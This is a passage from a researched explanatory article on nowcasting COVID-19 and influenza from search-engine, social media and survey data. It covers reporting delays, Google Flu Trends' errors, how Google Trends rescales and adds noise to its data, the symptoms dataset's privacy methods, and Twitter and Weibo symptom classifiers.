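# Nowcasting COVID-19 from search engine and social media data: methods, biases and accuracy

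## Why case counts arrive late, and what Google Flu Trends tried to do about it

Nowcasting means estimating the present value of something whose official measurement will come out later. Economists nowcast output and unemployment, and epidemiologists nowcast disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers and some health agencies tried to nowcast the new disease from symptom searches, social media posts and surveys of Facebook users. These sources were attractive because they were fast. A search company records a query as soon as someone types it, whereas a positive test takes days to reach a health department. But a search doesn't show that someone is infected, since healthy people search for symptoms too.

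Four terms recur in this work. Incidence is the number of new infections in a population in a given period, whether or not anyone tests for them. Reported cases are infections confirmed by testing and reported to the authorities. A nowcast estimates the present level of disease before the official figure is complete, and a forecast estimates a future level, for example 14 days ahead. Researchers do not always distinguish nowcasts from forecasts.

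### From an infection to a published number

A woman in New York City who catches the virus on the 1st of the month might feel ill on the 6th, wait to see whether it passes, and get tested on the 8th. The laboratory sends her positive result to the state's electronic reporting system, which forwards it to the city health department, where her case record appears on the 10th. The next published count includes her, at least nine days after she was infected.

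Only the delay after the swab is easy to measure, because laboratories record the specimen date. Greene, McGough and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* for residents who tested positive between March and May 2020. The median gap from specimen to report was 2 days, and one report in ten took 7 days or more. In the invented case, seven of the nine days of delay come before the swab, where no such record exists.

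Case counts also miss some infections, because some people never feel ill and others feel ill but stay at home. In early March 2020 tests were so scarce in New York that Greene and colleagues left the first three weeks of the month out of their evaluation. The expansion of testing through the spring matters as much as the scarcity, because reported cases can rise when more people can get a test, even if incidence stays the same. Clerical errors can also distort the data, as when one commercial laboratory entered its own address as the home of every patient in a batch and made a week of the city's neighbourhood estimates wrong.

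Because case reports arrive late, health departments keep adding cases to days they have already published. These later additions and corrections are called backfill. Until they are made, the latest days of an epidemic curve are too low, so a growing outbreak can look as if it has started to decline.

### Estimating today from the delays alone

The simplest way to correct for backfill requires no outside data. If F(d) is the share of a day's eventual reports that usually arrive within d days, and n(d) is the number that have arrived after d days, the estimated final count is n(d) / F(d).

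Suppose 30% of a day's cases usually reach the health department by the next day. If 30 reports have come in, the estimate is 30 / 0.30 = 100 cases. If a laboratory falls behind and the share drops to 20%, the same 100 cases produce only 20 reports, and dividing by 0.30 gives an estimate of 67, which is a third too low. A ten-point drop causes a smaller error for older days, because more of their reports have arrived. Once 75% of reports are normally in, it lowers the estimate from 100 cases to 87. Chance adds some error even when the share holds steady. With 100 true cases and a 30% share, the number of next-day reports will typically be between 25 and 35, which puts the estimate between about 85 and 115.

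Greene and colleagues used a more careful version of this arithmetic at the city health department from 24 March 2020. Their software learned the pattern of delays from the previous three weeks and accounted for the relationship between one day's cases and the next. When they later checked the estimates against complete counts, the 95% prediction intervals had contained the true figure on only about 16% of days. The estimates were mostly too high until mid-May and too low at the end of the month, as the delays changed. Using a two-week window and a statistical distribution that allows more day-to-day scatter would have raised coverage to 81% and cut the average error from 544 cases a day to 306. The team still considered the original estimates useful because they kept officials from mistaking the dip at the end of the curve for a real decline.

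Corrections of this sort estimate the eventual reported count, which differs from incidence because laboratories never report some cases. Searches and social media posts could help here. The woman in the example may well have searched for her symptoms on the 6th, four days before her case record existed, and she might have done so even if she had never taken a test. Laboratory backlogs don't delay search data either. However, Greene and colleagues point out that sources of this kind cannot distinguish a rise in influenza from a rise in COVID-19.

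### How Google chose its 45 queries

Google had already tried the idea on influenza twelve years before the pandemic. *How we help track flu trends* introduced its service, Google Flu Trends, which used Google's own search logs, in November 2008. *Bring back Google Flu Trends* describes an earlier attempt by Gunther Eysenbach, who in 2006 placed an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for flu and found that the number of clicks tracked the following week's cases.

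Google Flu Trends aimed to estimate the share of patient visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. A network of medical practices reports this share each week to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which published it one to two weeks late. The CDC figures were the reference series, the official data against which estimates are compared, but they have limits of their own. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) stressed in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that influenza-like illness may not rise and fall with actual influenza infections.

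Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, laid out the method. They took the 50 million most common queries that Americans had typed between 2003 and 2008, counted each one by week and by state, and divided each count by all searches in that place and week. The outcome is a query fraction, which does not grow merely because more people use Google. They then tied the query fraction Q to the share of doctor visits P with a straight line:

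logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

Here logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), which turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, and ε is the error.

The team used no medical knowledge to pick the queries. It fitted the equation with one query at a time in each of nine regions, which took 450 million fits. It then ranked the queries by how closely their predictions matched the CDC figures for weeks left out of the fit, and added them together one by one, starting from the top. Accuracy was highest with 45 queries and fell steeply after the 81st, "oscar nominations". The chosen 45 all concerned influenza, its symptoms, remedies and complications, or related diseases. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to influenza, including searches about high school basketball.

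Google Flu Trends' estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures over the training years and 0.97 over 42 further weeks from 2007 and 2008. They were about a day old, while the CDC's figures were a week or two old. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that the system was not a replacement for traditional surveillance, and warned that in a pandemic "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might inflate the estimates.

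### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

Within weeks of the paper's publication, in the spring of 2009, a new influenza virus, H1N1, began spreading through the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the model's correlation with CDC figures fell to 0.29 during the first wave and that it underestimated illness throughout the pandemic. Some later accounts say the opposite. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, says Flu Trends dramatically overestimated influenza in 2009, but both studies it cites for this claim found an underestimate in the first wave.

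The choice of queries partly explains the miss. Searches about complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and in 2009 people searched for these much less than expected from the seasonal pattern. The training data also came only from flu seasons, because the CDC supplied no regional figures for the rest of the year. In September 2009 Google introduced a new model with about 160 queries, trained partly on the first wave. Searches about symptoms made up 69% of its volume, up from 8% in the original.

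*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared both models with ten seasons of surveillance data.

| Epidemic | Area | Flu Trends model | Peak in official data (% of visits) | Peak in Flu Trends (% of visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | original | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Spring 2009 | Mid-Atlantic states | original | 4.9 | 1.4 |
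| Autumn 2009 | United States | updated | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Winter 2012–13 | United States | updated | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Mid-Atlantic states | updated | 5.7 | 13.0 |

The updated model did well in the autumn of 2009 but then began to overestimate flu activity. In the 2011–12 season its estimates exceeded the CDC figures by more than 50%. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated the start of the national epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

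Correlation hid much of this error. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 between Flu Trends and the CDC series in 2012–13, when Flu Trends overstated the epidemic more than twofold, and 0.91 for the first wave of 2009, which it missed. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether they reach the same height, so a curve at a tenth of the right level can correlate almost perfectly with the true one. It also depends on which weeks are included. Cook and colleagues got their 0.29 for nearly the same wave after leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage that Olson and colleagues kept in, which probably explains much of the gap. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, while Olson and colleagues concluded that a surveillance system has to get the timing of the onset, the height of the peak and the total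 size of the epidemic right.

### Overfitting, or a changed search engine

Critics suspected two causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. The first is overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data along with the real pattern. Google's team had 50 million candidate queries to match against only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), so some queries would fit by chance. Chance matches are especially likely with influenza because it comes every winter, as do unrelated events that people search for, such as basketball and the Oscars.

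Ginsberg and colleagues tried to guard against overfitting by requiring each query to fit all nine regions, but winter comes to all nine at roughly the same time, so a query that only tracked the season could still fit. Their test on 2007–08 data could not settle the matter either, because that was another ordinary winter and a model that partly tracked the season instead of flu would also have done well. The same objection applies to Cook and colleagues, who took the similar correlations in training and test seasons as a sign that the model was not overfitted. The spring wave of 2009 was the first real test out of season, and the model failed it. Overfitting could explain the failure, but so could a simpler possibility, that people search differently when flu arrives in May.

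Changes to Google's search page may also explain the run of overestimates that began in 2011. The model assumed a fixed link between illness and the share of searches about flu. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. If these prompts led each sick person to search twice instead of once, the share of searches about flu would rise, and so would the estimate, even if no more people were ill.

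The evidence for this is circumstantial but decent. The overestimates began within months of the first change. The new features would encourage searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from the flu, and these searches moved closely with the errors. Olson and colleagues leaned towards another explanation, that media coverage changed how people searched. Heavy coverage may well have inflated the 2012–13 peak, but it would not explain two years of overestimates. Nobody outside Google could test these explanations properly, because the company never published its list of queries.

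### What last week's figures could do

A nowcast is useful only if it is more accurate than a guess anyone could make without it. The simplest such guess is the persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. An autoregressive model predicts a series from its own recent values, using weights learned from past data. If the CDC's last two weekly figures are 3.0% and 3.6%, persistence gives 3.6% for the next week, and extending a straight line through both gives 4.2%.

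*The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009), published a month after the Ginsberg paper, compared searches with past CDC figures as predictors of flu levels. Searches from the week of 15 to 21 March could be used on 22 March to estimate that week's flu level. By then, or a few days later, the CDC would have published figures for the two preceding weeks, and those two figures predicted the level slightly better than the searches did. Adding searches to the past figures improved the prediction only a little. Goel and several co-authors published a formal comparison in 2010 with a similar result. According to *Bit by Bit*, it found that Flu Trends was not much better than a linear extrapolation from the two latest measurements.

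As Flu Trends drifted, it became less accurate than a model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. In the years after the 2009 update, its mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.311 for the simpler model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did carry information that the official figures lacked, but Google was using them badly.

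Google explained in 2014 that its earlier model had learned from CDC data once a year and then run through the winter without them. The replacement, which was used only for the 2014–15 season, took in official figures as they appeared. On 20 August 2015, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that Google would stop maintaining the public site and would offer its search data to research institutions. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, still hosts the archive, which ends with the 32nd week of that year. Seventeen days before the announcement, Lampos, Miller and colleagues, a team with members from Google, had published a better model in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015). It combined search data with an autoregressive component.

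### The case for the defence

Defenders of Flu Trends mainly argue that it should never have been used alone. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) built an autoregressive model of the CDC figures, retrained it every week on a sliding window of recent data, and added Flu Trends as an input. This cut the average error by between 16.0% and 52.7%. The larger figure somewhat overstates the value of the searches because it comes from a four-week window, which is too short for the baseline to work well. With a 16-week window, the reduction was 21.3%. Preis and Moat also used revised CDC figures, which nobody had in the week itself.

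Practices report late to the CDC, so its first figure for a week also contains an error, which most earlier critics of Google Flu Trends had ignored. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) used an archive of the figures as first released (vintage data) to compare both the CDC's first figure and the Flu Trends estimate with the final value. Even without the 2012–13 season, when it performed especially badly, Flu Trends still had a mean squared error about 2.5 times as large as that of the CDC's first figure. But its estimate was ready as soon as the week ended, six days before the CDC's.

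Kandula and Shaman then corrected Flu Trends with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, using the last three weeks of CDC figures and the matching Flu Trends estimates. For the current week, the correction reduced the mean squared error outside 2012–13 from 0.382 to 0.215, compared with 0.301 for an autoregressive-type model that used only the CDC's first-release figures. This is the best evidence in the system's favour. In 2012–13, the season that ruined the system's reputation, the correction reduced the error from 5.753 to 0.617, but the model without search data did better, at 0.431. Kandula and Shaman also forecast one to four weeks ahead, and adding the corrected estimates lowered the average error of those forecasts in every season. In 2012–13 it fell from 1.035 to 0.866, though that season's gain was not statistically significant.

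*Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, a 2015 forecasting study, used Flu Trends estimates for recent weeks when the CDC had not yet published figures or might still revise them heavily. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, the best-known critics of Flu Trends, wrote in *Twitter*, a 2014 reply in the journal *Science*, that the faults of Flu Trends were not inherent to the field. By 2015, ARGO, a successor for influenza, was combining search data and past case counts in one model.

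*Bring back Google Flu Trends* calls for the service to return, arguing that it was a young system that failed under unusual stress and that better methods now exist. It concedes that the pandemic made epidemiology daily news and changed what people search for. In spring 2020, searches for "flu" were far out of line with the amount of flu, which was normal for the time of year.

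## How search queries become a published data series

Ginsberg's team at Google chose its 45 flu queries by counting searches in the company's own logs. Few researchers who tried to nowcast COVID-19 had access to those logs, and most used figures that Google had already sampled, divided and rescaled. Some of those figures also contained random noise that Google had deliberately added. Any of these steps can change the published number even when the number of sick people stays the same.

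Researchers drew on three Google products. Google Trends is a public website that charts interest in any search term. Google Health Trends is an API (an interface programs use to request data) that Google opened only to approved researchers. The COVID-19 Search Trends symptoms dataset is a set of free files that Google first released in September 2020.

### What Google Trends does to a search

Google Trends uses a sample of searches, because processing all of the billions made each day would take too long. Google excludes some searches, such as repeat searches by one person within a short time and queries that contain apostrophes. Terms that very few people type appear as 0. Google also assigns queries to topics, so a researcher can look up a topic instead of a word. In *Infodemiologists Beware*, Myburgh (2022) gives the example of the topic water, which includes the misspelling "watre" and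 the Zulu word "amanzi".

Google then divides the topic's searches by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest value is 100. If n(t) is the number of searches for the topic on day t and N(t) is the number of all searches, the published search index is

index(t) = 100 × [n(t) / N(t)] / (the highest value of n / N in the request)

As in Flu Trends, dividing by N corrects for growth in the use of Google, but it also makes the index depend on searches unrelated to illness. Suppose people in a region make 1,000 fever searches a day out of 100,000 searches in total, a share of 1%. Then schools and offices close, people at home look up recipes and unemployment benefits, and the total rises to 125,000. Fever's share is now 0.8%. If the first value was the peak, the index falls from 100 to 80 even though the number of fever searches has not changed. A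 25% rise in fever searches over the same days would leave the index unchanged.

Google Trends rescales each series so that its peak is 100, which means a new peak lowers the earlier values. Suppose fever's share of searches is 1% in an ordinary week and 2% in the worst week so far. Google Trends shows these as 50 and 100. If a later week reaches 4%, a new request for the whole period shows 25, 50 and 100. Myburgh demonstrated this with the coronavirus disease topic, which gave different curves for the same days depending on whether he requested the past 30 days or the past 90.

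Someone who downloads the whole of 2020 in 2021 therefore gets March figures that may depend on a peak in November, which nobody could have known in March. Correlations don't depend on scale, so they are unaffected, but the scaling does matter for a rule such as "raise an alarm when the index passes 40", or for a model that keeps the weights it learned from an earlier download. A very high peak also compresses all the other values. The website shows whole numbers, so if ordinary weeks are at 2 on a scale set by March 2020, a 20% rise to 2.4 still appears as 2.

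Google also adds small amounts of random noise to the data to protect privacy. It warns that an isolated spike in a rarely searched term may be only this noise.

The Google Health Trends API avoided the rescaling. It returned the probability that a short search session in a given place and period included the topic, so researchers could compare states. Delphi's *Google Health Trends* describes a daily series, starting in February 2020, that used the API to track searches about loss of smell, such as "why cant i smell or taste". Google reported areas with little search volume as 0, so the series for a small area could jump between 0 and its real level from one day to the next. Delphi stopped updating the series in March 2021 and says Google had dropped support for access. But Myburgh was still downloading data from the API in July 2022, so Google can't have closed it to everyone.

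### The symptoms dataset, step by step

*Using symptoms search trends to inform COVID-19 research* (Gabrilovich, 2020) announced Google's symptoms dataset. The dataset covered about 400 symptoms and conditions, at first only for searches in English and Spanish in the United States. It gave daily or weekly figures for the country, the states and many counties. *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) described how Google produced the figures.

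Google first matches queries to symptoms, and one query can count towards several. Google's user guide, *COVID-19 Search Trends symptoms dataset* (2021), gives the example of "acid reflux and coughing up mucus", which counts towards cough, heartburn and gastroesophageal reflux disease.

Next, Google limits how much any one person can add. On a given day, a user counts at most once towards each symptom in each region, and towards at most three counts in total at each level (country, state or county). Bavadekar and colleagues illustrate this with a user who searches for fever twice in Santa Clara County, once in San Bernardino County and once in Clark County, Nevada, and also searches for cough in Clark County. This person adds one to fever and one to cough in the national figures. In the county figures, the person could add to four counts (fever in three counties and cough in one), so Google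 arbitrarily discards one of them, which in this example is the cough.

About 75% of users search for at most three symptoms a day, so according to Google the limit excludes little data. But it probably excludes more of the searches made by people who are ill. Someone with COVID-19 who looks up fever, cough, headache, fatigue and loss of smell in one evening is counted for only three of them. The limit also protects against the repeat searches that may have inflated Flu Trends, because a user's second fever search on the same day adds nothing to the count.

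Then comes the noise. Google used differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about a single person from published figures. Take two versions of the search records, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one user's activity on one day. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

Google set ε at 1.68 for each user's activity on each day. Since e^1.68 is about 5.4, including a user's searches from one day can make any published result at most about 5.4 times as likely as it would be without them.

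To meet this guarantee, Google adds a random number to every count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero with a sharp peak and exponentially shrinking tails. It split ε across geographic levels, giving 1.1 to counties, 0.37 to states and 0.168 to the country. The scale of each level's distribution, b, sets the typical size of the noise and equals 3 divided by that level's ε, because one person can change up to three counts by one each. National counts therefore get the most noise and county counts the least, but the noise hardly matters when national counts run into the thousands.

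Google then divides the noisy symptom count by the number of people who used its search engine in the region that day, after adding noise to that number too. Google Trends instead divides by the number of searches. In the fever example, if existing users made the extra 25,000 searches, Google Trends would show a fall of a fifth and the symptoms dataset would show no change. If new users made them, both would fall.

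The final step multiplies the result by a scaling factor. Google set the factor so that the highest value in a region's first release, across all its symptoms, was 100, and then kept it fixed. Later values can therefore exceed 100, and a new peak doesn't lower earlier values. The exception is the weekly data for the United States, which got a new factor on 15 December 2020, so files from before and after that date use different scales.

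Each region has its own scaling factor, so a value of 40 for fever in one county does not mean the same as 40 in another. Google tells users not to compare regions, and Delphi gives the same warning in *Google Symptoms*, the documentation of its own feed of these data. Yet Delphi calculates its figures for metropolitan areas by averaging county values, weighted by population. Suppose 1% of users search for fever in each of two equally populous counties, but the highest share that any symptom has reached is 2% in the first county and 4% in the second. Fever then has a value of 50 in the first and 25 in the second. If searches double in the first county alone, the average rises by 25 points, but if they double in the second alone, it rises by 12.5. Google's charting tool, *Explore COVID-19 Symptoms Search Trends*, avoids this problem by dividing each value by the median for that symptom in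 that region, which cancels the scaling factor.

### Why small counties go blank

Noise of a few searches can badly distort a count of 5 but barely affects a count of 5,000. Google therefore drops a value unless it has at least a 50% chance of being within 25% of the figure before noise was added.

Laplace noise is no larger than t in either direction with probability 1 − e^(−t/b). Setting this to one half gives t = b × ln 2, which is about 1.89 for a US county, where b = 2.727. So half the time the noise moves a county's count by less than 1.89 searches. The rule keeps a value only if 1.89 is no more than a quarter of the noisy count, so it removes noisy counts below about 7.56. This ignores the noise in the number of users, which raises the threshold slightly where there are few users.

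| Level | Portion of ε | Noise scale b | Standard deviation of the noise | Smallest noisy count that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.168 | 17.857 | 25.3 | 49.5 |
| State | 0.37 | 8.108 | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| County | 1.1 | 2.727 | 3.9 | 7.6 |

Suppose that one Google user in 1,000 searches for fever on an ordinary day. A county with 20,000 daily users would have 20 searches. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 19% of that count, and Google would almost always publish the value. A county with 2,000 daily users would have two searches. Google would publish a value only when the noise raised the count from 2 to at least 7.56, on about one day in 15.

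The published values would average about 10 searches, five times the true number. If an outbreak doubled the true number to four, they would still average about 10, because the tail of a Laplace distribution has the same shape wherever it is cut. For a county this small, the size of a published daily value therefore carries no information about illness. The outbreak would change only how often a value is published, from about one day in 15 to one in seven.

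Google publishes weekly figures for places with too few searches for daily ones. It adds up the seven daily counts and applies noise only once, at the same scale as for a single day. Two searches a day add up to 14 a week, a count that would be published about 95% of the time. For each symptom, Google ranked a country's regions at the same level by search activity and checked them from most to least active. Once at least 11 of the last 20 regions checked had lost more than half of their daily values between February and July 2020, it switched the region it had reached and all those below it to weekly data. It made this choice once and kept to it. Where even the weekly counts were too small, it published nothing.

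The weekly figures are more reliable but less useful for a nowcast, because they can't be calculated until the week is over. Delphi took only the daily values. In its county series, a missing symptom counts as 0 as long as another symptom in the same group has a value. One group is the average of anosmia (loss of smell), ageusia (loss of taste) and dysgeusia (distorted taste). If anosmia has a value of 6 and the other two are missing, the group's value is 2. If anosmia stays at 6 the next day and ageusia crosses the threshold with a value of 5, the group's value rises to 3.7. A single extra search could have caused this apparent 83% rise, which carries over into any forecast that uses the series.

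The figures were also published late. Google usually updated the files twice a week, and each update covered searches up to about three days before its release, so Delphi puts the delay at 3 to 10 days or more. The woman in the earlier example searched on the 6th, and her case record appeared on the 10th. Her search would have entered the symptoms dataset between the 9th and the 16th. People outside Google could therefore lose much or all of the lead that searches had over case records.

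### The same request on different days

Because Google Trends uses a sample of searches, two people who make the same request can get different answers. Rovetta (2021), in *Reliability of Google Trends*, tested how much the answers differ. Between 8 and 27 December 2020, he repeatedly requested scores for searches containing "coronavirus" or "covid" in two past periods, one from February to early December and the other from 20 February to 18 May. For each period, Google Trends gives each place a single score that compares its search interest with that of other places.

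Country scores were fairly stable. Italy scored 100 in every download, although 6 of 62 countries appeared on only some days for the longer period. City results were much less stable. Of 24 Italian cities, 8 appeared on only some days for the longer period and 11 for the shorter one. Taranto appeared in one of 13 downloads for the longer period, with the top score of 100.

Rovetta then correlated the scores of Italian regions with their COVID-19 cases. For the longer period the correlation was −0.29 on 8 December and −0.36 the next day, and over all the downloads it ranged from −0.23 to −0.42. For the shorter period it ranged from 0.04 to 0.29, which he describes as a change of 625%. That percentage is so large because 0.04 is close to zero. Still, a researcher who downloaded the data once could have reported either no relationship or a weak positive one. The regions' scores were close together,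 so small shifts in the sample were enough to reorder them.

The experiment covered one query, which people probably typed more often to read the news than because they felt ill, and it compared places rather than days. It therefore doesn't measure how much a daily curve for a symptom would vary from one download to the next. Either way, it is sensible to follow Rovetta's advice and download the data on at least seven different days, then use the average along with its range.

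Averaging can't help when Google changes the sample itself. In July 2022 Google emailed users of the Health Trends API to say that it would draw on "a more comprehensive sample of search requests". It made the change on 18 July and applied it to all data from 1 January 2022 onwards. A month earlier, Myburgh had downloaded weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries (12,630 series) for another project. He downloaded the same series again on 22 July and compared the two sets.

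The old and new figures agreed closely for 2019, 2020 and 2021, with median correlations of 0.955, 0.961 and 0.956. For 2022 the median was 0.262, and a quarter of the series had correlations of 0.04 or less. Myburgh also ran software that flags unusually large differences between the two downloads. The first five months of 2022 accounted for 79% of the flagged weeks, and the new figure was higher in three-quarters of those. Some of the drop in correlation may come from the short span, since about 20 weeks of data are less likely to include the large swings that make two curves agree. But a short span would not make the new figures mostly higher, so the change in sampling must explain a good part of the difference.

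Neither set can be checked against the full search logs, so Myburgh could not tell whether Google was right that the new sample was better. Even if it was, the break in the series is a problem for nowcasting. The new sample starts on 1 January 2022, when the Omicron variant was driving infections to record levels in many countries. If a model had been trained on the 2020 and 2021 figures and then given the new ones, part of the change in sampling would have appeared in its estimates as a change in disease.

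From 13 May to 6 August 2024, a fault at Google made all values in the symptoms dataset 25% to 50% too low, and Delphi reports that the lost data cannot be recovered. Delphi's control group, which tracks searches for conditions such as type 2 diabetes and hair loss, dropped too. Those searches would not be expected to follow a respiratory virus, so their drop indicated that the apparent sharp fall in respiratory symptoms that summer was a data error.

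### What researchers can still get

Delphi's documentation lists its feed of the symptoms dataset as inactive, with no updates after 16 November 2025. It does not say why, or whether Google stopped publishing the data or Delphi stopped collecting them. Gabrilovich wrote in 2020 that Google intended to keep the dataset available "for the duration of the pandemic", and the feed continued for two and a half years after the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over.

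People were still using the data when the feed ended. Delphi had added a group of eye symptoms in February 2025 to watch for H5N1 bird flu. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025), published the month the feed ended, drew on Delphi's Google series and its Facebook survey. Two weeks before the end, *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (PopHIVE, 2025) reported that the CDC's figures on respiratory viruses had been paused since 26 September, and offered electronic health records and Google searches to fill the gap. A second source is most useful when official data are interrupted, and Delphi's feed was one of the easiest to use.

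The Google Trends website remains open to everyone. On 24 July 2025, Google (2025) announced an official Google Trends API, an early test version that is only partly open. Its values keep the same scale from one request to the next, which solves the worst of the rescaling problem. Someone tracking a symptom can therefore fetch only the latest week and add it to the earlier ones. The data run to two days before the request and are available by day, week, month or year, for countries and their regions. They still show relative interest, not numbers of searches.

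Access to the Google Trends API has grown slowly. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications* quoted Google as saying it would admit the first testers around mid-September and "start very small". In August 2026, Google was still taking applications for the test version and said it could not yet open the API to everyone.

The API also covers only the past 1,800 days, so in early December 2026 its data start in the last days of 2021. Researchers can't use it to rebuild a nowcast of the first two years of the pandemic or to train a model on them.

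### Symptom questions that never reach a search engine

All of these series assume that people who feel ill ask a search engine about it, but many now ask a chatbot. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Search engines still reach more people. In an earlier KFF poll, 68% of adults had used one for health advice in the past year and 32% had used AI. The polls counted people, not questions, so they do not show how many searches chatbots have replaced.

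Qiaoni Shi, Kai Zhu and Kai Gu of Bocconi University estimated how access to ChatGPT Search affects traditional searches of all kinds, using the fact that OpenAI opened the feature to different groups of users at different times. According to PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds*, they followed more than 45,000 US households from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that access reduced traditional search queries by 9.4% on average, and by 17.0% after twenty weeks. The data cover only desktop computers, and many people presumably look up a fever on their phones. Earlier evidence is weaker. Search Engine Journal describes a study of 4,394 people who began using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. Their searching rose for a while and then declined, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a lasting fall.

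Symptom searches seem likely to have fallen by more than the 9.4% drop in searches overall. A study that UCLA Anderson Review summarises found that people who took up chatbots moved their questions there but kept using Google to get to websites, and a symptom search is usually a question. An equal fall would not move the search index, because the index divides symptom searches by all searches, but a larger fall would lower it. In the earlier example of a region with 1,000 fever searches out of 100,000, if total searches fall by 9.4% and fever searches fall by 20%, fever's share drops from 1% to 0.88%, and the index falls by about 12% with no change in illness. A series that divides by users, as the symptoms dataset did, would fall by nearly 20%, because people who still open Google to reach other websites still count as users.

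Google now places AI summaries above the results of health searches, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026). Someone who gets an answer there may not search for a second or third symptom. Google Trends filters out searches that Google's AI products generate themselves, so these are not counted as human interest. Google does not explain whether questions people type into its chatbot-like AI Mode count as searches.

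No published study appears to have measured how any of this has affected symptom-search series. The error would be hard to spot because it would build up over months and look like a run of mild seasons. It would probably also vary with the age of the local population, since KFF found that adults under 50 were more likely than older people to ask AI about their health.

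## How social media posts and Facebook surveys become a signal

Researchers see searches only as counts, so they cannot tell why someone looked up "fever". Social media posts are easier to interpret, since a post saying that its author has had a fever since Tuesday is fairly good evidence of illness. But people post far more about masks, politics and lockdowns than about their own symptoms, so researchers have to pick out the posts that report illness. The surveys of Facebook users avoided this step by asking people directly whether they were ill.

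### From a post to a daily count

The first step is to collect posts. Twitter, which became X in 2023, let outside programs receive new posts containing chosen words and search for older ones. *Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a public collection that began on 28 January 2020 and used search to add tweets from as early as 21 January. The free stream supplied only 1% of tweets, which left few from any small region.

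Only posts that contain at least one of the chosen words enter the data. In *Fusing Low-Latency Data Feeds with Death Data*, Rosato, Moore and colleagues filtered Twitter for symptom words such as fever, cough and anosmia in English, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They left out "coronavirus" because tweets containing it rarely came from people with symptoms.

Keywords alone can't show who is ill, or when. *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text* gives the examples "I hope I'm not gonna get a cold", from someone who is well, and "Last month, I had a fever", from someone who has recovered. Researchers therefore label a few thousand posts by hand and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts the rest. Rosato and colleagues sorted tweets into five classes: unrelated, the user ill now, the user ill in the past, someone else ill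 now, and someone else ill in the past. They then added up the last four, so a past illness was counted on the day the user tweeted about it.

The next step is to locate each tweet. Only about 1.65% of tweets include coordinates. For the others, Rosato and colleagues used the place listed in the user's profile, where the user may no longer live.

The last step is to count each day's tweets. The Liverpool-based team removed retweets and corrected for server downtime by checking which of the day's 96 quarter-hours had no tweets. If 8 were empty, it multiplied the day's count by 96/88, or about 1.09. This works well if people tweet at a steady rate, but a two-hour failure at 4 a.m. loses far fewer tweets than one at 8 p.m.

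### Fifteen million posts from Weibo

The largest early test of the method used Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Because Weibo's search page returned only about 1,000 posts per query, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnosis on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*, built a pool of users instead. They started with 5 million active users from earlier research, added those users' followers and the accounts they followed, and repeated this until no new users appeared. The final pool had 250 million users, about 48% of Weibo's monthly active users.

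The team searched the pool's posts for 167 keywords and kept 14,983,647 posts from 1 November 2019 to 31 March 2020. It chose the keywords by reading Weibo from late January to early March 2020, and they include "remdesivir" and the names of Wuhan's emergency hospitals. Nobody could have written that list in December 2019, so the study doesn't show what a system running at the time would have caught.

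Eleven people labelled 11,575 posts as reports of illness in the author or the author's immediate family, reports of illness in others, or other COVID-19 posts. They agreed almost perfectly on the 138 posts that all of them labelled. But the definition of a "sick post" was broad. One of the team's examples is about a man in another village who had drunk too much and turned out to have a temperature of 38°C.

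The trained classifier found 394,658 posts about the author or their family and 97,635 about others, together 3.3% of the collection. The team combined the two groups and divided each day's count by the total number of posts the users in the collection wrote that day.

Shen and colleagues then ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what that other series' own past can do. Their equation was

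ΔC(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ ΔC(t−i) + Σ bᵢ ΔS(t−i) + c · I(t) + ε(t)

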